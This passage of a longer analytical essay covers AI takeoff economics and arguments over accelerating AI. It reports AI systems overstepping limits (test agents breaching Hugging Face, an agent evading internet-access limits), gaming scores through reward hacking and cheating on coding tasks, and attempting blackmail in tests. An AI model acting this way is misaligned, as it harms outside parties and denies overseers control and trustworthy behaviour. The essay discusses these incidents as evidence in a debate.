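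Probably more than a fifth of growth depends on research. In standard growth theory, firms keep adding equipment per worker only because technology keeps improving. Without better technology, each extra machine adds less output than the last, until new investment only replaces what wears out. If capital deepening follows from better technology in this way, about half of growth depends on research, because research accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity.

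Erdil and Barnett consider a related objection, that the statistics miss much of the benefit one firm's research brings to others. They reply that even if *all* productivity growth came from research, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues imply that 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, still only half the figure for labour.

But all these figures describe small changes in an economy where human researchers are scarce, so they are weak evidence about an economy with thousands of times as many researchers. Output is also an imperfect measure of value, since a cure for cancer might be worth far more to people than its price. Erdil and Barnett can reply that, as well as a discovery, a cure needs laboratories, clinical trials and factories, where most of the work is not research.

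### How automated labour could make growth explosive

Economists often describe output with a formula such as

*Y* = *T* × *K*<sup>0.4</sup> × *L*<sup>0.6</sup>

where *T* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If firms double their capital and nothing else changes, output rises by only 32%, because there are no extra people to use the new equipment. But once machines can do the work, chips and robots count as labour, and firms can build more of them, as Hanson also argued. Doubling both inputs then doubles output, which pays for the next doubling.

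If a larger economy also learns to do things better, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, and growth speeds up. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and Erdil and Barnett think it could produce growth ten times as fast as today's. It also gives them an answer on capital deepening, because extra machines no longer lose value when there are too few workers to run them. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already reviewed the arguments about growth on this scale in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Unlike Hanson's growth modes, Erdil and Barnett's case does not rely on history repeating itself, but it requires machines that can replace nearly all human labour, because if people remain essential for even a modest share of tasks, those tasks will hold back the rest.

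*GATE* (2025), Epoch's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, turns this account into a simulation. One part relates computing power and better algorithms to what AI can do, and another relates AI's abilities to the share of work it automates. The third part models economic growth, with people choosing how much to invest and very fast investment being costly. Investment buys computing power, which leads to more automation, which raises output and allows further investment.

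Users can change GATE's assumptions in an online version and see how its results change. The model has more than forty parameters, according to an essay on Epoch AI's site about how soon AI could do its author's job. Adjusting so many parameters can produce very different futures, so GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for showing that broad automation will come first.

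Epoch produced GATE collectively, but the essay on broad automation gives only Erdil and Barnett's opinions. Neither Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil on explosive growth and the returns to software research, nor Jaime Sevilla signed it. Sevilla's main worry is that AI will concentrate power, which could happen whichever jobs are automated first. In 2025 Epoch also published an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a title which suggests that Epoch has no settled position.

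### Which jobs AI can take over first

Erdil and Barnett tested the common view that research is mostly reasoning, which AI systems are getting good at. They looked at 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six of the tasks, including writing articles and applying for grants, required nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

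They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required only reasoning, skilled computer use, or physical presence. Much of the work required more than reasoning. They conclude that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could also do most other jobs, and that AI would by then have already automated many of the more routine ones.

This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, which matters most for takeoff. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers and can often tell quickly whether an idea has worked. Erdil and Barnett can still point to the long projects and coordination with colleagues that AI research involves, but the physical part of their argument does not apply.

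AI companies also have a motive to automate their own research first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a blog post, predicts that they will put their best people to work on abilities that help build the next model, because those gains compound. For a year or two, public models would then perform well below their potential at unrelated tasks. On this view, automation would seem gradual to AI researchers but more abrupt to teachers or novelists.

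### The returns to research

Even if AI research is the first job to go, progress may not run away. Let *A* be the level of AI software, roughly the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *L* be research effort. A common model of research gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, while a lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better and researchers use up the easy ideas.

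With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster and cleverer ones, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises over time only if λ is greater than β, and each doubling of software takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

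Suppose that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.19 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 9 days | 1 month | 4.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 months | 10 months | 25 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. At β = 0.8, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into less than eight months. This cannot happen because there must be some best possible software, so the equation has to fail at some point. At β = 1.25, software still improves a thousandfold in about two years, but progress keeps slowing.

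So a modest difference in β determines whether automated research accelerates or slows down. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. In the table, *r* is 1.25 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Automated research accelerates when *r* is above 1. Epoch's estimate for computer vision, which has some of the best data, is about 1.4. Erdil and Barnett don't think research effort is the only thing that progress requires, but after looking across several kinds of software, they conclude that if it were, an explosion driven by software alone would be "about as likely as not".

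### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need compute. Epoch estimates that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other work apart from the final training of its products. The question is how far more researchers, or smarter ones, could make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that researchers *L* and experimental compute *C* matter equally at the start and together produce a research input

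*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. When σ equals 1, the formula turns into the square root of *L* × *C*. Set both inputs to 1, keep compute there, and multiply researchers by 900. At σ = 1 the research input rises 30-fold, and more researchers would raise it further without limit. At σ = 0.7 it rises only about 4.5-fold, and even infinitely many researchers could not raise it much above 5. They would have plenty of ideas and almost no means of testing them.

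Erdil and Barnett claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would stop a software explosion before software had improved tenfold. The equation gives the same result even under assumptions fairly favorable to an explosion. If researchers count for 90% of the research input at the start instead of half, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 as in the case that exploded in the table, progress accelerates only until software is about 6.6 times better. After that, the shortage of experiments outweighs the feedback. To go faster, the AI company needs more chips, and so more factories and power stations. AI could speed up that work too, but only by spreading into many other industries.

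However, the figure of 0.7 comes from a study of capital and labour in US manufacturing (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), and nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect. Erdil and Barnett admit that there is no good estimate for AI, but they offer some circumstantial evidence. Among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at three to four times a year. Scientists have also automated much of their programming and laboratory work without setting off an explosion of discoveries. On this basis, they consider a software explosion unlikely but do not rule it out.

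Erdil and Barnett's comparison with earlier automation is weak evidence about full automation. If one step in a chain of ten still needs a person, automating the other nine may help only a little, and automating the tenth can then help enormously. Erdil and Barnett expect a lack of experiments to limit progress as that tenth step does, but this is the assumption in dispute.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

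The most detailed argument against them comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, accepts that limited compute and the months it takes to train each new model would slow progress. But better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If that continues, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments.

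In the formula for research input, this means that *C* rises along with *A* even without new chips, and if *C* rises as fast as *A*, the bottleneck disappears whatever σ is. Whether compute is a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers need. Small tests need less compute as algorithms improve. A test at the scale of the largest current model always uses a large part of the available compute, and better algorithms do not allow more of these tests if researchers keep using every chip they have.

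In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this last point against Erdil and Barnett. Growth in compute has not let laboratories run more of these very large experiments, because the largest models have grown just as fast. Yet software has still improved quickly. If these experiments matter most, the rapid growth in compute explains that progress less well than Erdil and Barnett suggest.

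Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen if an AI company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute stayed constant. Software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Later progress depends on *r*, for which they start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision.

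They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to try out new ideas, and to 1.2 to allow for good ideas becoming scarcer as software approaches its limits. Each of these adjustments is proportionally larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

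Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance that progress would speed up after the initial jump. Assuming that only research effort matters, Erdil and Barnett gave this roughly even odds, so the two teams are close on the returns to research and differ mainly on compute. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that σ equals 1, which means that enough AI researchers can always make up for a lack of experiments. They expect the explosion to last for several tenfold improvements instead of less than one.

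They also give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one year. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

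The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected faster progress. In its forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland relied less on estimates of *r*. They estimated how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI unaided, then how much AI would speed them up. Their median forecast was that it would take eight months to go from an AI that codes better than any person to one far better than the best human AI researchers. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, that is about six years of progress in eight months. Their own model gives only a 20% chance of progress faster than in the AI Futures scenario.

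Erdil and Barnett reply to both groups that economists usually find production harder to speed up than looking at a single input would suggest, and that AI research should not be treated as an exception without evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, but their own numbers still allow for a dramatic change. With σ at 0.7 and equal shares, a 900-fold increase in researchers would initially make research about 4.5 times as fast, which is within Davidson and Houlden's range, although the speedup would not reinforce itself for long.

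Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems or make them safe. Events in 2026 do not fit that assumption well. Ghaffary notes in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face.

### How much AI sped up AI research by 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, was doing. The company graded the work on Epoch's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated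 closely with people. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Six months is a very short time for such a change, but if that 26% of the work became instantaneous and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people have to spend more time checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Erdil and Barnett describe this kind of bottleneck, but this one comes from a shortage of human attention, which AI reviewers might one day relieve.

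The measurements have weaknesses too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that Anthropic drew its figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and that it acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. No other company publishes the figure in the same form, and there is no standard method. Earlier in the year, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that most of the existing evidence came from benchmarks, which might not reflect how much research AI automates in practice.

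OpenAI's spending is a similar case. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth a day by late August. At that rate, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth over 250 working days. OpenAI must think the agents are useful, but a company's spending on an input does not show how much that input speeds up the whole project.

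*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to connect these facts with the theory. Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, led the group of economists who wrote it. One of them, Phil Trammell, is affiliated with Epoch. The paper examines whether progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort yields better software. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links, multiplied together, exceed 1.

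They set the link from effort to software at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the link from software to capability at 6.5, measured on Epoch's capabilities index. The link from capability to effort must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

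To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that a Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Even that is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold over the whole period, Claude would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

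This result favours the sceptics, but not by much. The average could hide a recent change. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on how fast software improves. Anson Ho of Epoch estimated in 2026 that the efficiency of the whole process was rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else is unchanged, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, technical workers in a survey by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points comes to about 4% a point.

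Another calculation in the same paper makes a self-sustaining acceleration look further off. It uses laboratories' spending on running AI researchers to estimate how much capability adds to research, on the theory that companies spend more on inputs that are worth more. For the acceleration to sustain itself, this spending would have to reach about half of a laboratory's research budget under the paper's most favourable estimate, and slightly more than the entire budget under the least favourable. But the estimates are several years old, and laboratories do not publish the spending figures, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

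In a July note about the work for METR (2026), two of the authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts and hidden feedback

AI may well speed up some parts of AI research and then run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues also give the example of code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, so further work can at most double it. Progress would then come in a spurt and stop until AI could also help with the harder parts.

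Training compute could also limit progress. Some of the best recent algorithms seem to help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms, however many AI researchers it had. But people may have discovered algorithms suited to large runs because they kept making the runs larger. Researchers who could not buy more chips might find methods that don't need more.

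An acceleration could also be limited to tasks that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics. AI might then get rapidly better at improving scores on tests of AI research while remaining poor at messier jobs, with little effect on the economy at first. In that case there would be a real software explosion, but its economic effects would be slow, as Erdil and Barnett expect. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might find ways of learning that improve AI more broadly.

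Steady progress today is weak evidence that the feedback from AI self-improvement will stay weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, but the acceleration may take several generations to become visible. Progress can also be rapid with the number below 1, for instance if companies keep buying chips. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also says that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

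### Whether ordinary work is going first

Erdil and Barnett's forecast about the order of automation has not done well so far. At Anthropic, Claude was leading a quarter of AI research by August 2026, while most other businesses had seen little change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies seem to have automated their own work well ahead of everyone else's, as the post on slow takeoff for AI research predicted.

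The comparison is not entirely fair. Anthropic chose to measure the kind of work where its product is strongest, and its staff have unusually good access to it. Much of Claude's work there is programming, which is also an ordinary job at thousands of other companies. Erdil and Barnett also claimed that much of the workforce would be replaced before AI took over research entirely, and that takeover had not happened anywhere by September 2026. They could still be right if the last parts of a researcher's job, such as deciding which problems are worth a year's work, turn out to be as hard to automate as they think.

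Their argument about compute has fared better. AI companies have kept buying chips even as AI does more of their research. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing by about 3.3 times a year, and a laboratory that could get the same progress from software alone would have little reason to pay for so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration even where the feedback from AI research alone is too weak to do so. It resembles what Erdil and Barnett call a "general automation explosion". AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors, who are paying in advance for automation that has barely begun in the wider economy.

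## The argument that speeding AI up is good

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu want broad automation to come soon. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI systems can use to learn whole jobs. Someone could accept all of Erdil and Barnett's forecasts about broad automation and still want it to come as late as possible.

They argue in several essays that people can correct misalignment by trial and error as AI develops, and that delay deprives people now alive of years of health and a great deal of wealth. They give those people's interests heavy weight against the interests of future generations. They also argue that one firm changes little, because technology follows its own course.

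In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that people with the founders' beliefs had more than enough reason to start the company. But he rejects those beliefs, especially that AGI is fairly far off, that its problems will be easy to solve, and that speeding AI up won't make those problems harder.

### Evolution, gradient descent and what an AI will want

The founders defend trial and correction most fully in an essay against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what an AI trained by present methods will want once it is powerful. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce but left us with a love of ice cream. They argue that an AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up wanting something that only resembles helpfulness,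 and that a powerful one would pursue it at our expense.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection had much cruder control than AI developers have. It could act only on genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Developers use gradient descent, a procedure that measures how far a network's output is from the desired one and adjusts all the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. They think this is more like how a child learns than how a species evolves. A child raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will almost certainly come to agree.

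They are right that evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent. But developers can control a network's numbers without controlling its goals. As one reader objected on LessWrong, the training data may fit many different goals equally well. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes their tests. The goals "write code that works" and "get the tests to pass" lead to the same behaviour nearly every time, so training may not determine which one the model learns. The behaviour differs only when the model finds a way to pass the tests with bad code.

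The LessWrong user S.K. wrote the most detailed reply, copying out the essay and adding comments throughout. S.K. pointed out that societies have also taught people that sex outside marriage is wrong, with much less success than the lending example would suggest. Upbringing is a better predictor of what people will approve of than of what they will do when they want something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it seemed friendly. The founders compare this suspicion to worrying that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone, which they consider silly without a specific reason to think so. We can dismiss the worry about the colleague because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. We know much less about AI systems,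 but millions of people use them every day in situations that were not in the training data, and the founders are right to count that as evidence.

### Human vices or alien ones

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems behaving badly, which they consider evidence of alien drives. Anthropic's Claude models have attempted blackmail in tests and cheated on coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update. The founders point out that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a human being. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They argue that if it would be acceptable to create superintelligent humans, it should be acceptable to create superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

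S.K. gave some stranger examples. One version of ChatGPT became fixated on spirals and got its users to post about them, and Claude models left to talk to each other drift into a kind of mystical rapture. Even Grok's outburst was not a very human reaction. According to S.K., Grok announced that it was Hitler after an xAI employee instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

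But it may not matter much whether the vices are human. S.K. wrote that if AI systems have our drives, aligning them could be as hard as stopping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been. People behave tolerably well partly because other people can stop them, and history gives little reason to trust anyone who can't be stopped. A flaw is also more dangerous in a model than in a person, because every copy of the model may share it. Still, the founders' reading somewhat weakens the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's values are extremely unlikely to match ours, but a system that absorbs human vices from its training has presumably absorbed other human traits too.

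### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers have to solve alignment while AI is weak, and that their solution must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. The founders see no sharp line between these two stages. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people will be able to study the failures. They note that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without OpenAI discovering a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version.

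Even if AI improves gradually, some system will be the first that could win against humans. Its makers get only one try with that system, and they cannot fully rehearse for it, because an AI that expects to lose has a reason to behave. S.K. notes that current models can probably already tell when they are being tested. S.K. also cites the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI one version at a time, as the founders recommend. The researchers cannot read how one version reasons, so they don't notice that it is misaligned until its successor has turned against them. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only that gradual progress can still end in disaster.

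The founders need failures to become visible before they become fatal, each version to resemble the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and time to make repairs. They expect to have that time, partly because they doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control on its own, but a company that exists to speed AI up shortens it. Aircraft became safe over decades, as investigators examined crashes and manufacturers changed designs. The founders could reply that engineers learned much more from aircraft in service than they would have learned by waiting. That is true, but it supports continuing to build and test, not doing so as fast as possible.

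### What the agent incidents of 2026 add

The essay appeared in November 2025, before AI agents had seriously tested its argument. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. OpenAI said it found that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached outside organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its controls, and in September it paused again after another agent got round limits on its internet access.

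The founders can cite these failures as considerable support for their argument. They happened while people could still stop the agents, and the companies learned from them. The agents had been assigned a hacking task, and METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which looks more like cheating in an exam than a bid for power. The founders had also named reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to get a high score, as one of the most plausible future risks in their essay.

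Yudkowsky and Soares can claim that training produced systems that went past limits their makers had set in pursuit of a score, which is roughly what they mean by not getting what you train for. Developers had been patching their models for years by then, but making the models more obedient as chatbots had not made them more obedient when hacking. A company also has difficulty correcting its systems when it does not know what they are doing, and in the Hugging Face case the victim announced the break-in before the developer knew whose agents were responsible.

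Neither side can learn from these cases whether a model might hide a long-term plan. They do show that OpenAI stopped work as part of its correction. Such brief pauses are compatible with trial and correction, and arguably part of it. But if so, the pace of AI should depend on how quickly developers can find and fix failures, and evidence from 2026 suggests they were already struggling to keep up.

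### What a year's delay costs

S.K. also wrote that an AI with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of bringing utopia would not be worth creating until the danger was negligible. The founders disagree because people would die during the delay. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifies acceleration largely by the benefits it would bring to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress and much greater prosperity.

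For illustration, suppose that AI will end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives, unless it kills everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay means about 60 million more deaths. If the delay reduces the chance of everyone dying by Δ, it saves 8 billion × Δ lives on average. These numbers are equal when Δ is 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk from, say, 10% to below 9.25%.

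The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. In general, the break-even reduction is

*D* / (*N* + *F*)

where *D* is the number of deaths that the year's delay fails to prevent, *N* is the number of people alive, and *F* is the number of future people who would never live if everyone died.

| Assumption | Risk reduction that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends nearly all deaths, and only the living count | 0.75 points |
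| AI adds 20 years to each life, and only the living count | 0.25 points |
| AI prevents one death in ten, and only the living count | 0.075 points |
| AI ends nearly all deaths, and 80 billion future people also count | 0.07 points |
| AI ends nearly all deaths, and 10<sup>23</sup> future people also count | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> points |

The second row uses years of life instead of deaths. If the average person has 40 years left and AI would raise that to 60, the 60 million people who die during the delay lose 20 years each, while everyone loses 60 years in a catastrophe. The break-even figure is therefore a third of the one in the first row.

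Even the first row is slightly too high, because the people an early launch saves from disease still have to survive the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, only 80% of the 60 million would live, and the break-even reduction falls to about 0.6 points.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would lead to about 600 million deaths on the first row's assumptions, and would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 percentage points to make up for them. With Barnett's median date of 2045 for transformative AI, the number of deaths might be much smaller, since the delay would probably end before the technology was ready, though slower research could still push that date back. People with the latest timelines therefore have the least to lose from a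 fixed date like this, although they often oppose delay.

Much depends on whether AI would end most deaths. The founders say little about this. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) has a short passage near the end about cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to that essay, criticizes the passage for containing no evidence or argument. It also raises the concern that governments which no longer need their citizens' work may stop looking after them. In that case, many people might not get the cures even if AI made them possible.

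Erdil and Barnett themselves argued that cures need laboratories, trials and factories as well as discoveries. Even if cures take decades to arrive, starting the whole sequence a year later would delay each one by a year, and people would die waiting for it. Slow progress in medicine reduces the harm from a delay mainly because many people now alive would die before the cures arrived, with or without the delay.

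### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk an academic subject, so his calculations on whether to speed AI up surprised many readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who already exist.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

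(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the gain is only 20 years, because AI does not solve ageing, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%. One reader objected that the calculation would also approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everybody would find monstrous.

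Bostrom also asks how long to wait if the risk falls as safety research advances, since governments aren't limited to choosing between now and never. He concludes that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The longest delays are justified when safety progress is somewhat slow, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Caring less about the distant future, or about each extra year in an already long life, generally lengthens the best delay. On the second point, Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

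Bostrom's assumption about deaths overstates the harm of short delays. In his basic timing model, everybody has the same chance of dying each year, and a life expectancy of 40 years makes that chance one in 40, or 2.5%. In a world of 8 billion people, this means 200 million deaths in the first year. But by his own count 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8%. Death rates rise with age, so a constant rate puts too many of the deaths in the model's early years.

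This can change the answer. Suppose that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. At a death rate of 2.5%, a year's wait must reduce the risk by more than 2 points (2.5 × 0.8) to be worthwhile, so there is no reason to wait. At 0.75%, the threshold is only 0.6 points, and waiting is worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk has fallen to about 7%.

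Bostrom's more elaborate model gives the founders some support. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly rapid for about another year. He therefore often recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. A company that speeds up the first stage helps only if somebody can impose the pause, which the founders may not be able to ensure. Bostrom thinks the pause may be easier to influence than the development, but he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

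In Bostrom's analysis, old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. But in *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His objection is partly about the odds, since the case for haste is weak for anyone who thinks waiting would greatly reduce the danger.

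### How much future generations count

One LessWrong commenter observed that if humanity accepted a 1% risk of extinction for every year it gained, it would more likely than not be extinct within a century. That is correct, since the cumulative risk would be about 63%. But without better medicine, nearly everyone alive today would be dead in a century anyway, so the objection is much stronger if future generations count. Bostrom left them out, and says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the forum version of his paper, that finding the best date all things considered also requires weighing other factors.

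Barnett's post *The standard case for delaying AI* describes how many in the community reason about this. On this view, delay gives people time to work out regulation and alignment, which lowers the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The possible future population is so vast that even a small reduction in this risk outweighs whatever people now alive lose by waiting. In the last row of the table, which is based on 10<sup>23</sup> future lives, a figure Barnett uses, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by less than a trillionth of a percentage point.

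A moderate preference for the living is not enough to outweigh the interests of future people. For 10<sup>23</sup> future people to matter no more in total than the 8 billion alive now, each must count for less than a ten-trillionth as much. Someone who wants the interests of the living to decide the matter therefore has to reject adding up lives in this way altogether, or deny that AI threatens the future lives.

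Barnett observes that hardly anybody judges other policies by their effects over billions of years, and he sees no reason to make an exception for AI. He has also argued that extinction and replacement are different. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, he writes that AI systems replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but not an astronomical one, because the future would not necessarily be empty. If AIs went on to build a civilisation as valuable as ours, the loss would be 8 billion lives, and the break-even reduction would return to 0.75 points.

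But if the AI civilisation were worth even 1% less than a human one, the loss would be equivalent to 10<sup>21</sup> human lives, which would far outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. So even if AI successors might have worthwhile lives, Barnett's reply works only if we have no idea whether their future would be better or worse than ours. He seems to think this is roughly right, since he considers the impartial arguments for delay weak and highly uncertain. Yudkowsky strongly disagrees, because he thinks almost any values other than ours would produce a future of little worth. The same disagreement applies to Hanson's argument about descendants.

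People who care about future generations need not wait until the risk is almost zero, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the EA Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who wanted to stay alive should accept even more. If so, the people who run AI companies may be willing to launch at a risk too high for everyone else, including those not yet born.

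### What one firm can change

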